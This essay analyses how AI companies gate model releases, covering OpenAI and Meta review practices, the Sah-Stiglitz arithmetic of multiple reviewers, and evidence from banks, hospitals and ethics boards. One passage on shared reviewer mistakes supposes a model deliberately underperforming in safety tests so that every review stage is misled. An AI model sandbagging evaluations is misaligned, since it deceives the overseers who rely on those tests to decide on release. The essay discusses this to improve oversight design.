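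OpenAI's directors seem to have learned of the test by luck. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and mentioned it. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had raised it during the meeting. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the episode as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023. In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Even if she is right, the comparison does not address the complaint that the test skipped review.

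In another dispute, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. If the account is right, only Toner's request kept the directors from relying on a review that had mostly not happened.

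The best-documented case is a claimed exemption. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath in recorded testimony that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and confirmed that what Kwon and Altman were telling her was "not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went to the board anyway.

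Steven Molo, one of Musk's lawyers, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it needed none, the local news outlet Piedmont Exedra reported. If this was the model Murati meant, her testimony contradicts Molo on the more damaging point, because she said the review took place. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit boards, testified that a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming that Molo could prove his account.

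*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* noted that the allegation about Altman's statement had appeared in The New Yorker before the trial, so the trial added only Murati's confirmation under oath. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had other grievances, including Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also criticised the directors' decision to dismiss him and testified that it had put OpenAI at risk of falling apart. Her account is good evidence that Altman's statement did not match Kwon's, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive her, because an executive can misremember or misunderstand a lawyer's advice.

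OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a top competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. When The Verge asked Altman why the old board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the board. Musk plainly has motives of his own, but none of these answers addresses what Altman told Murati about the legal department.

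OpenAI's 2025 framework would handle Murati's problem better in one respect, because the SAG, not the legal department, now decides whether the framework covers a release when that is unclear. An executive could no longer settle that question by citing a lawyer, but could still tell a colleague that the SAG had already ruled, and the colleague would have to check, as Murati did.

### Meta's questionnaires

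Meta has gone furthest in letting software decide which products people review. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report, says that until recently human evaluators did almost all of the company's privacy and integrity reviews. These reviews check new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of toxic content. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. NPR found that the plan covered critical algorithm updates, new safety features and changes to how users may share content.

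At Meta, product teams fill in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risk from their answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. Meta defended this by saying that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle complex cases. It also told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses. Products in the European Union follow a separate process.

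A plan to automate nine in ten reviews could still be limited to low-risk changes, if nine in ten changes really are low-risk. Many changes to a social network are trivial, such as new button colours, and automating their review gives reviewers more time for issues like child safety. But the examples in the documents make it harder to believe that only low-risk changes would be automated, since a critical update to an algorithm that selects what people see is not obviously trivial. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact, and that such reviews need expertise from several disciplines.

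Meta's questionnaire is a weaker filter than OpenAI's automated tests because it relies on what the product team writes about its own product, while OpenAI tests the model itself. A team will not mention a danger it has not noticed, and even a good AI reader cannot recover what the form leaves out. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta director of responsible innovation, told NPR that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He accepted that automation could streamline reviews but expected their quality to suffer if the company pushed it too far.

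An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to conduct privacy reviews of its product updates since 2012, and the company said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was nevertheless moving from manual reviews to automated ones and cutting jobs in its risk organisation as it did so.

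### How wide to make the trigger

Sending every release to review can make the reviews worse. Suppose a safety group has 60 working days of staff time each month. It can spend ten days on each of six proposals, but if a broader rule sends it 60, it has only one day for each, even if one of the models is dangerous and the other 59 are harmless. The group can rank proposals by danger and spend more time on the riskiest, but then it is itself exempting most of them from serious study. Every team also has to wait for review, including teams trying to ship a security fix.

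A narrow trigger saves reviewers' time by leaving product teams to classify their own work, but the teams' mistakes will more often exempt a release than send it to review. A team that Meta or any other company rewards for speed has a reason to treat doubtful cases as exempt, and those are the cases review exists to examine. This can happen without dishonesty, because team members know their product's purpose better than its possible abuses and have a launch date to meet.

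The better arrangement is for teams to send a short notice of every new model, update and change in access to someone outside the product line, who would select the few that need full review. OpenAI's procedure is close to this for the models it covers, since all of them get automated tests and a few are studied in depth. But it does not require this notice for releases that a team considers outside the framework.

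A log of exemptions would be the easiest addition. Each entry would name the release, the rule that exempts it, the person who granted the exemption and the evidence. Murati could have checked Altman's statement by looking for an entry from the legal department, instead of questioning two colleagues. A log can also show patterns, such as a team exempting its last 40 updates and referring none for review. But it contains only the exemptions that somebody records. Nobody appears to have requested an exemption for the Indian test, so catching that release would have required comparing the log with a technical record of which models were running and where.

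Requiring a second signature adds a check before launch. Murati in effect provided that check when she refused to rely on Altman's word. The signature adds little protection if the second person reports to the first or has too many forms to review each one carefully. At Meta's volume, requiring a human signature on every exemption would bring back much of the work the company wanted to automate. A second signature makes more sense for rarer and riskier decisions, such as exempting a new model or giving outsiders access before clearance.

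Random checks suit the large number of small exemptions. Suppose a company picks each exempted release for a full review with probability p, and n releases in a year have wrongly escaped review. If the checks always recognise a mistake, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one release in ten checked and 20 wrongly exempted, that chance is about 88 percent, so a team that routinely abuses exemptions will probably get caught. With only one wrongly exempted, it is 10 percent. Meta's audits of its automated decisions are the nearest existing example. Their value depends on how many decisions Meta audits and whether the auditors can reach a different answer from the questionnaire, because an auditor who reads only the same form will repeat the same mistake. An audit after launch comes too late for the rare release that could do severe harm at once, so a company should require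 the second signature on those exemptions and use random checks for the rest.

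## How extra stages change the rate of wrong decisions

A company asks for a second review or signature in the hope that one person will catch what another missed. Whether this works depends on how the company combines the two opinions and how independent they are.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in final form in 1986) works out the arithmetic for two extreme arrangements. The two economists wanted to compare planned economies with markets, but noted that the same reasoning applied inside large firms. In a *hierarchy*, a lower reviewer passes approved projects up to a higher one, and a project goes ahead only if both approve it. A binding veto creates this arrangement. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that the first reviewer rejects goes to the other reviewer.

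### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers judge a proposal independently, and each approves it with probability p. In a hierarchy, both must approve, so the proposal passes with probability p². In a polyarchy, it passes if the first reviewer approves (probability p) or if the first rejects it and the second approves (probability (1 − p)p), for a total probability of p(2 − p).

The difference between the two results is 2p(1 − p), the chance that the reviewers disagree. It is positive whenever the outcome of a review is uncertain, so a polyarchy lets through more good proposals and also more bad ones. Choosing between the two rules means deciding whether to accept proposals on which the reviewers disagree. Sah and Stiglitz would accept these proposals if their average net value is positive, and reject them otherwise.

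In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 proposals are safe. Each reviewer approves 90 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. The first reviewer passes 720 safe proposals and 40 unsafe ones. If a second reviewer must also approve, 648 safe proposals and 8 unsafe ones remain. The table compares this rule with others.

| Approvals required | Safe proposals approved (of 800) | Unsafe proposals approved (of 200) | Unsafe share of all approvals | Share of safe proposals stopped |
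|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 720 | 40 | 5.3% | 10% |
| Both of two | 648 | 8 | 1.2% | 19% |
| Either of two | 792 | 72 | 8.3% | 1% |
| All of three | 583 | 2 | 0.3% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 778 | 21 | 2.6% | 3% |

The last row comes from *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), which extends the model to a committee of n members that approves a proposal if at least k of them favour it. The probability of approval is the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. A committee of three that decides by majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer, though it needs three reviews of every proposal.

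Larger committees make fewer errors. One with eleven members that requires eight approvals would stop about 15 of the 800 safe proposals and approve only about one unsafe proposal in 4,000. As the committee grows, its error rate approaches zero, provided the required share of approvals lies between the rates at which members approve unsafe and safe proposals, here 20 and 90 percent. Adding stages to a hierarchy never achieves this, because with enough stages it stops nearly all proposals, including the safe ones.

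Suppose the reviewer only advises, and a chief executive with the same error rates ignores half of the reviewer's objections at random. The company approves 684 safe proposals and 24 unsafe ones, so about 3.4 percent of its approvals are unsafe. If the chief executive ignores every objection, the figures are the same as with one reviewer.

Together, AI companies resemble a polyarchy, because a dangerous capability reaches the public as soon as any one company releases it. Suppose five companies each have an equally dangerous model, and each has two independent stages that together pass 4 percent of unsafe proposals. The chance that at least one company releases its model is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent.

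Repeated attempts can have a similar effect inside one company. Sah and Stiglitz assumed that no reviewer sees the same project twice. If a product team resubmits an unchanged unsafe model and the reviewer judges it independently each time, a 20 percent chance of approval on one attempt becomes a 36 percent chance over two. Reviewers can prevent this by keeping a record of what they rejected and asking what has changed.

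### How many stages are worth having

In the example, the second required approval stops 32 more unsafe proposals but also 72 more safe ones, so it is worth adding only if a false approval is more than 72/32, or 2.25, times as bad as a false rejection. For a third stage, a false approval has to be more than about 10 times as bad, and for a fourth, about 46 times. This threshold rises because each stage leaves fewer unsafe proposals for the next one to stop, while the next one still stops a tenth of the safe proposals that reach it.

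In general, let α be the share of proposals that are safe, s the chance that a reviewer approves a safe one, and u the chance that a reviewer approves an unsafe one. Let L be the cost of a false approval divided by the cost of a false rejection. Ignoring the cost of the reviews themselves, a company with n stages should add another if

L > [α/(1 − α)] × [(1 − s)/(1 − u)] × (s/u)ⁿ.

Sah and Stiglitz also included the cost of reviews and found that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when reviews cost more or when the proposals are better to begin with. A hierarchy saves some work compared with a committee, since in the example the second reviewer reads 760 proposals instead of 1,000. But reviewing in sequence takes longer, and a project can lose value if a competitor finishes first.

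Severe AI harms make L very large. If a false approval did 1,000 times as much harm as a false rejection, the formula would justify six stages, which would stop 47 percent of safe proposals. The eleven-member committee would have a much lower total loss from errors at that ratio, because it could approve a proposal despite a few mistaken objections. A company that keeps adding vetoes might therefore get the same safety with fewer false rejections by pooling opinions instead, if it can find enough people who judge independently.

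### Reviewers who share mistakes

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports that Procter & Gamble often reviewed new product proposals more than 40 times before they reached the chief executive. If each review had been an independent veto that passed 90 percent of good ideas, fewer than two good ideas in 100 would have survived. Presumably the reviewers passed almost everything, tended to agree with each other, or could comment on proposals but not reject them.

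Sah and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that their formulas assume independent judgments. If every added reviewer always repeats the first one's decision, 5.3 percent of approvals remain unsafe however many reviewers the company adds. A second reviewer who copies half the time and otherwise judges independently lowers the share to 3.4 percent, the same as an independent adviser whose objections the chief executive ignores half the time.

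Reviewers can make the same mistakes even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that 80 percent of unsafe models have faults that any reviewer would notice, and the other 20 percent have faults that no available test can reveal. Each reviewer still approves 20 percent of unsafe models, as before, but all reviewers approve the same ones, so additional reviewers would not catch any of them.

Several stages of an AI release decision usually rely on the same tests, which is a serious problem. If a model has deliberately underperformed in them, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its chief executive may both favour release because of the same misleading results. A second reviewer with different tests, or with direct access to the model, is likely to catch more errors than a reviewer who reads the same report more carefully.

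### Reviewers who relax

Suppose a reviewer working alone passes 20 percent of unsafe proposals. The company adds a second reviewer, and each now passes 45 percent because they expect the other to check carefully. Even if they judge independently, about 20 percent of unsafe proposals (0.45 × 0.45) get past both reviewers, so the second review stops no more unsafe models than one careful reviewer did.

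Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how good a project must look before they approve it, and found that reviewers in a hierarchy should set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy. If both reviewers in a hierarchy insisted on near certainty, they would reject too many good projects. In one version of the model, when good projects are scarce, the most profitable plan is for one reviewer to be strict enough to stop every bad project and for the other to pass every good one. The lenient reviewer then contributes nothing, which does no harm as long as the other really is strict. The danger at an AI company is that the safety group and the chief executive each expect the other to be the strict one.

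When the evidence is clear, reviewers have less room to adjust their decisions to what others do. Sah and Stiglitz showed that if each committee member receives only a yes-or-no signal, and that signal is right more often than wrong for both good and bad projects, every member does best to follow it, whatever the others do. A fixed pass mark on a test is closer to such a signal than a general judgment that a risk is acceptable.

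### The rejected proposals nobody follows up

A final decision maker who sees only the proposals the first reviewer passed cannot tell how many safe ones that reviewer stopped. In the example, the chief executive receives 760 of the 1,000 proposals, and 40 of those are unsafe. Even if the chief executive later learned which 40, two very different reviewers could have produced this result. One could have received 800 safe proposals and wrongly stopped 80, while the other received only 720 and stopped none. Both would have rejected 240 proposals in total, so the chief executive could tell them apart only by examining the rejections.

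The company could do this by having a separate team examine a random sample of rejected proposals more deeply. If the first reviewer stopped 80 safe proposals, a third of the 240 rejections were mistakes, and a sample of 30 would contain about ten mistakes. An estimate from a sample that small is imprecise, but still much better than none. With ten mistakes in 30, the true share of rejections that were mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to a half, which means that the reviewer stopped between about 5 and 14 percent of safe proposals.

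Frontier AI companies have too few flagship models for such a sample, though they could sample minor updates and changes in access. Releasing a rejected model just to see whether it does harm would also be reckless, so the second team has to rely on further testing. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up the chance to see how the model behaved in public use.

The missing record also distorts reviewers' incentives. Releasing a harmful model may hurt people and attract press coverage, whereas rejecting a safe one at most disappoints the product team. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards rejection, unless the people who want the launch have more influence over the reviewer's career.

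### Evidence from funds, banks and hospitals

To test the model, a researcher needs to know which projects an organisation rejected and how they turned out. Csaszar found such data in mutual funds, since a stock that a fund declines to buy still has a public price. The study covers 153,457 purchases by 609 American funds from late 2004 to early 2007. In 233 funds the managers decided unanimously, in 52 each manager could buy alone, and the other 324 had a single manager.

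Csaszar counted a purchase as a false approval if the stock did worse over the following quarter than the average stock in the fund's usual range, and a failure to buy as a false rejection if the stock did at least as well as that average. Csaszar then compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same range, to judge funds in different markets on the same scale.

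The results went in the direction the model predicts. Funds whose managers could buy alone bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for funds that required unanimity. They also made fewer false rejections and more false approvals, each by roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. Single-manager funds fell in between, but Csaszar could not distinguish them statistically from the unanimous funds. The effects were small compared with the randomness of the stock market. All the factors in the analysis, including fund structure, together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either error.

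The study's design has weaknesses. Funds rarely changed their structure, so it compares different funds instead of the same fund before and after a change. Csaszar also assumed that co-managers decided unanimously when the published description did not explain how they worked together. Still, the study is the best evidence that the trade-off between the two errors exists in real organisations. The two kinds of error cost a fund about the same, and no structure had a lower total cost of errors than the others. For a company facing severe AI harms, the trade-off would favour requiring more approvals, because a false approval would do far more harm than a false rejection.

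The mortgage approval process at a large European bank comes closer to an AI company's safety review, because the second reviewer had different incentives from the first. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined 76,372 of the bank's mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans they made, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone, but riskier ones also needed a risk manager's approval. Berg compared loans on either side of this cutoff, and loans from before and after the bank moved it in May 2009.

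The second approval cut defaults by more than half. After the change, among mortgages for 90 to 100 percent of a property's value, 4.36 percent of borrowers who just avoided the second review defaulted. Among those rated one step worse, whose applications a risk manager had to approve, 2.54 percent defaulted.

Yet the risk managers accepted about 80 percent of the applications they saw. For rejections alone to halve the default rate, the rejected 20 percent would have had to include about 60 percent of the future defaulters. Loan officers may also have become more careful about which applications they sent up. Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Such an official rarely has to block anyone, because people behave better when they expect a challenge. If so, the second review made loan officers more careful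 instead of letting both reviewers relax, which suggests that a second reviewer helps most when that person has no stake in the launch. However, Berg could observe defaults only on loans that the bank granted, so the study cannot show how many reliable borrowers the risk managers turned away.

An extra layer of management made lending worse at an Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. The bank added a layer to any branch whose business stayed above a set level for eight quarters in a row. In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) compared these branches with others in the same district, looking at loans small enough for the lowest layer to approve. New lending fell by 9.9 percent at the branches with the extra layer, as one would expect from a stricter hierarchy, but late payment rose by 30 percent.

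The simple model cannot explain this, because it treats each reviewer's accuracy as fixed. Skrastins and Vig think the longer hierarchy produced less useful information about borrowers. The damage was smaller in states with more corruption, where closer supervision could help more. The new layer did not necessarily add a second approval to each small loan, so their study is weaker evidence about vetoes than Berg's. But it shows that a company can add a level of management, approve fewer projects and still choose worse ones.

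Hospitals have tried adding a second reviewer by having two nurses check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an earlier study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. Taken at face value, these rates mean the second nurse caught less than a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed. The researchers doubted that such a small improvement mattered clinically.

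One reason may be that the second check is often incomplete or not independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that some nurses verify a dose independently while others confirm what a colleague has just told them, and both can be recorded as a completed double-check. In a hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check. An AI company that counts signatures could likewise count reviews that were incomplete or not independent.

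Rare harms are also hard to study. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from two nurses to one and recorded four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. Nine errors are too few to show that the second nurse was unnecessary. The problem is worse for AI companies. If one release in 100 caused a severe accident and a second reviewer halved that rate, a conventional statistical test would need about 4,700 releases with the second reviewer and 4,700 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

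A company could learn more quickly by planting faults. Its researchers could secretly make some test models unsafe, send them through the ordinary review and record which stage caught each one. After a few dozen tests, the company would have a rough idea of how often its second reviewer catches faults the first missed, at least for the kinds of fault its researchers thought to plant.

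## Research ethics boards and the veto superiors cannot override

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines research on people before it begins. At an American university, most of its members work for the institution whose studies they judge, and the institution wants the grants that fund those studies. Yet if the board refuses a study that federal rules cover, neither the dean nor the university's president can let it go ahead.

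The principles behind this system come from the Belmont Report of 1979. A commission created by Congress wrote it after scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Federal agencies turned the principles into regulations called the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other departments and agencies follow. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its own similar rules to trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

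### How a board reviews a study

A board needs at least five members with varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The outsider does not have to be present for a vote. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

*Institutional Review Boards*, a 2023 report by the U.S. Government Accountability Office, describes three routes a study can take. Some research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. HHS advises institutions to have someone other than the researcher decide whether an exemption applies. OpenAI's framework lacks this safeguard when a product team feels sure that a release is outside the rules. Types of research on a federal low-risk list can get expedited review, in which one experienced board member reads the study alone. "Low-risk" here means no more danger or discomfort than people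 meet in daily life or a routine medical examination. Anything riskier goes to the full board, where a majority of members, including at least one nonscientist, must meet to review it.

To approve a study, the board has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks that the researchers will select participants fairly, get their informed consent and protect their privacy. The board can approve the study, require changes or disapprove it. Researchers must report any change to an approved study before making it, and the board re-examines riskier studies at least once a year.

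### Two rules that work in opposite directions

The veto comes from two sentences of federal regulation, *Sec. 46.112 Review by Institution* in title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. University officials may stop a study that the institutional review board (IRB) has approved, perhaps because it would cost too much, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". In mid-2026, the government's online edition of its regulations, the eCFR, still had both sentences in *§ 225.112 Review by Institution*, another agency's copy of the Common Rule, and in the FDA's equivalent, *§ 56.112 Review by institution*.

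Expedited review reverses the asymmetry. Section 46.110, as worded in the eCFR in July 2026, gives a lone reviewer all the board's powers except the power to disapprove. A reviewer who thinks a study should not happen can ask for changes or pass it to the full board, which can refuse it. HHS's *Use of Expedited Review Procedures* (2003) tells boards to keep their other members informed of approvals.

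The Common Rule therefore contains both structures that Sah and Stiglitz analysed. A board and a university official form a hierarchy, since both must approve a study. An expedited reviewer and the full board form a polyarchy, since the full board can still approve a study that the reviewer did not. With the hypothetical reviewers from the earlier example, the polyarchy passes nine times as many unsafe proposals as the hierarchy.

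The lenient rule makes sense for studies where a false approval would do little harm and a false rejection would waste useful work. But it depends on someone sorting the studies correctly, and boards sort them differently. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one hospital improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve gave it expedited review and two took it to a full meeting, so the two full boards could refuse the study, but the expedited reviewers at the other twelve sites could not.

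### How often boards refuse

Boards hardly ever use the veto. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a 1984 study of one teaching hospital, whose board reviewed 168 new proposals in a year and disapproved none. It postponed a decision on 13, of which researchers revised and resubmitted nine, which passed, and dropped four. In a 1987 survey, heads of political science departments reported 181 proposals, of which boards cleared 22 after changes and refused none. These figures are old and come from few places, but they are consistent.

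A board that never refuses a project may still be doing its job if researchers drop bad ideas before submitting them or fix them when the board asks. A survey of 61 institutions in the mid-1970s found that their boards had changed half of all projects or asked for more information about them. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge control over AI partly by how many decisions change after a challenge, so they would presumably count this in the boards' favour.

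Most of the changes in that survey concerned consent forms, and the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a later study of 104 reviews by 20 panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of reviews, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the risks of the proposed research with its benefits. Where the risk was more than minimal, they did not address how to reduce it in 21 percent of reviews. Members may have settled some of these points before the meeting or thought them obvious, so their silence is imperfect evidence. Still, counting changed proposals reveals little about safety unless somebody checks what changed. An AI company's safety group could send back every proposal for clearer wording in the system card without ever strengthening a safeguard.

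Some direct evidence of false approvals also comes from a federal advisory committee, which in the 1990s re-examined the documents of 125 studies that government agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. The committee had serious or nearly serious ethical concerns about 14 percent of them, all of which involved more than minimal risk. Two thirds of the sample involved radiation, so the figure does not describe research in general.

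### One protocol, several verdicts

In 1982 Goldman and Katz sent the same three proposals to 32 university boards, 22 of which took part. Each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they cited different faults.

The chair of one of these boards replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job and that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent. The first point has some merit, and people still disagree about how closely boards should examine research design. But it does not explain why the boards found different faults in the same consent form, since everyone agrees that boards should check consent forms.

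A planted fault tests reviewers better when they do not know about it. GAO investigators ran such a test from January 2008 to March 2009, and Kutz (2009) described it to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. They invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk". The investigators then asked three commercial boards to approve a trial.

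Two boards rejected the proposal. One asked for the results of animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and one of its employees later called the proposal "junk". A member of the other said it was the riskiest thing the board had ever seen. The third board asked for a consent form that a fifth-grader could understand, decided that the device was "probably very safe" and approved the trial unanimously. It had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the claim was false.

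None of the three boards questioned the forged licence. Two rejected the proposal because they read it carefully, and a fraudster with more medical knowledge might have satisfied them. An AI safety group that reads a product team's report without running any tests has the same weakness.

ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the lenient board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast said it had thought its members' credentials would protect the system. In April 2009 it announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

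### Choosing a lenient board

The rule that officials cannot override a board protects participants less if the applicant can go to another board. Suppose each board has an independent one-in-three chance of approving a dangerous study. An applicant who can try three boards in turn will get an approval about 70 percent of the time (1 − (2/3)³). If some boards are always lenient, as Coast may have been, an applicant who knows which ones they are needs only one attempt.

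The investigators picked boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, so we cannot infer from one approval in three how many boards are lenient. But a company looking for an easy approval would choose boards in roughly the same way.

The investigators also tested the demand for easy approval by setting up a fake board with invented officials, which HHS registered through an online form. They advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!", and a real company submitted a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Five other companies made inquiries. We can't tell from one submission whether the company wanted leniency or only speed, but it was evidently ready to let a board with no medical expertise and no real members approve surgery on people. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved it without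 registering with any agency.

Commercial boards have since grown, from reviewing 25 percent of the drug research in the FDA's records in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, although the pandemic, which disrupted universities and hospitals, may have inflated the later figure. Two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the commercial boards' share, or roughly 44 percent of the total. Having so few companies makes it harder to shop around for a board, but if either company tends to overlook a problem, many trials are now affected. Some experts GAO interviewed worried that a board that profits from its clients would be quick to approve their studies, while others praised the training and resources of the commercial boards' staff.

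Federal policy has moved towards a single board for each study. Traditionally, every hospital or university in a large trial got approval from its own board. The National Institutes of Health has expected the multi-site studies it funds to use one board since 2018, and the Common Rule has required this for much federally supported research since January 2020. The FDA proposed a matching rule in September 2022.

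When a single board reviews a study for every site, boards can no longer disagree about it. When each site had its own board, if one board out of 14 noticed a serious danger, it could stop the study at its own site and would probably alert the others. With a single board, nobody else formally reviews the study. The choice of board also matters more because its decision applies at every site, and sponsors often have a say in which board is chosen. Supervision can also be weaker. Four university or hospital boards told GAO that they reviewed studies for other institutions but made no routine visits to those studies.

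### Delay, and whether anyone is safer

Researchers complain most about how long ethics review takes. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of a study that only observed patients with brain injuries. The median wait was 114 days, and waits ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a British centre. The median was 98 days where one central approval covered a whole country and 189 days where extensive local review followed the central one.

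Defenders can point out that boards do not cause all of the delay. In the American study of 14 boards, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards took 14 days to approve them. Patel and colleagues thought that unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the rules might explain the slow submissions, which would make the system, though not the reviewers, partly responsible. University boards also rely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs and may try to improve a study as well as check it. Two university boards took about 18 weeks to reach final approval, compared with three weeks at two commercial boards, but the sample is tiny and nobody knows whether the extra 15 weeks protected anyone.

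The most serious criticism of the boards is the lack of evidence on whether they protect participants. HHS and the FDA oversee about 2,300 boards. HHS's research protection office aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year of all kinds. Inspectors check whether a board followed the regulations, and as of 2023 neither agency had assessed whether the boards' reviews kept participants safe. Officials reply, reasonably, that no validated measure exists and that boards are only one of several protections. In the 1970s survey, at least 96 percent of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants to some extent, but these respondents either ran the reviews or had to pass them.

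GAO suggested several ways to measure effectiveness, including mock proposals like the one it had used in 2009. HHS consulted experts in 2023 and 2024 but adopted no new measure. GAO still marked its recommendation as implemented because the agencies had held the discussion it asked for. The FDA reviewed its own inspections and found that commercial boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years.

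After half a century, the binding veto has a firm legal basis, but there is almost no data on its outcomes. The design is sensible, but an AI company that copied it would be doing so without proof that it works.

### Why AI releases are a different problem

Under the Common Rule, a board weighing a study's risks is supposed to leave out the "possible long-range effects" of using the study's findings, which are most of what an AI release review is about. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, argue that this leaves a large gap. A board protects the people in a study, but not those whom the results might later harm. Many boards decline to review a study at all if it is about an algorithm and not about a person.

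One argument for the restriction is that a board that could weigh distant effects might block a study of crime or drug use because its members disliked the policies the findings could support. Harms to participants are narrower and easier to debate with evidence. But the main dangers of a released model fall on people outside any study, such as the owner of a computer attacked with the model's help, who never signed a consent form and could not have withdrawn. A reviewer at OpenAI who ignored how people might later use a model's knowledge would have almost nothing to review.

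This matters for the veto because a reviewer with wider grounds for refusal has more ways to err. A release board that could reject a model over any conceivable effect on society would have grounds to reject every model. It would need limits of a different kind, perhaps like OpenAI's thresholds for severe harm, so that a chief executive who could not override the board would at least know what would satisfy it.

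Another difference is that an ethics board's veto comes from a federal regulation, section 46.112, which a university president cannot repeal. An AI company could write the same rule into its framework, with its safety group in place of the ethics board, and delete it a year later. At OpenAI, leadership can approve changes to the framework unless the board of directors steps in. A company's veto would be closer to a university's if it could be removed only by the directors, or by a public official under an agreement like those with California and Delaware.

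Some of the boards' routine procedures would carry over to AI companies more easily than the veto. Researchers must report every change to an approved study before making it, and a single reviewer can approve minor changes through expedited review. If AI companies did this for model updates, a product team could no longer decide alone that an update was too small to report. Expedited review would also suit small updates, since one member of the safety group could approve them within a day and only the whole group could refuse them.

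### Stanford's condition on funding

In 2020 Bernstein and colleagues designed an Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University to try to fill the gap they describe. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI agreed that one of its grant programmes would not release money for a project until the researchers had completed the review. The designers tied the review to funding because nearly all researchers need it, whereas most AI research at Stanford never went before an IRB.

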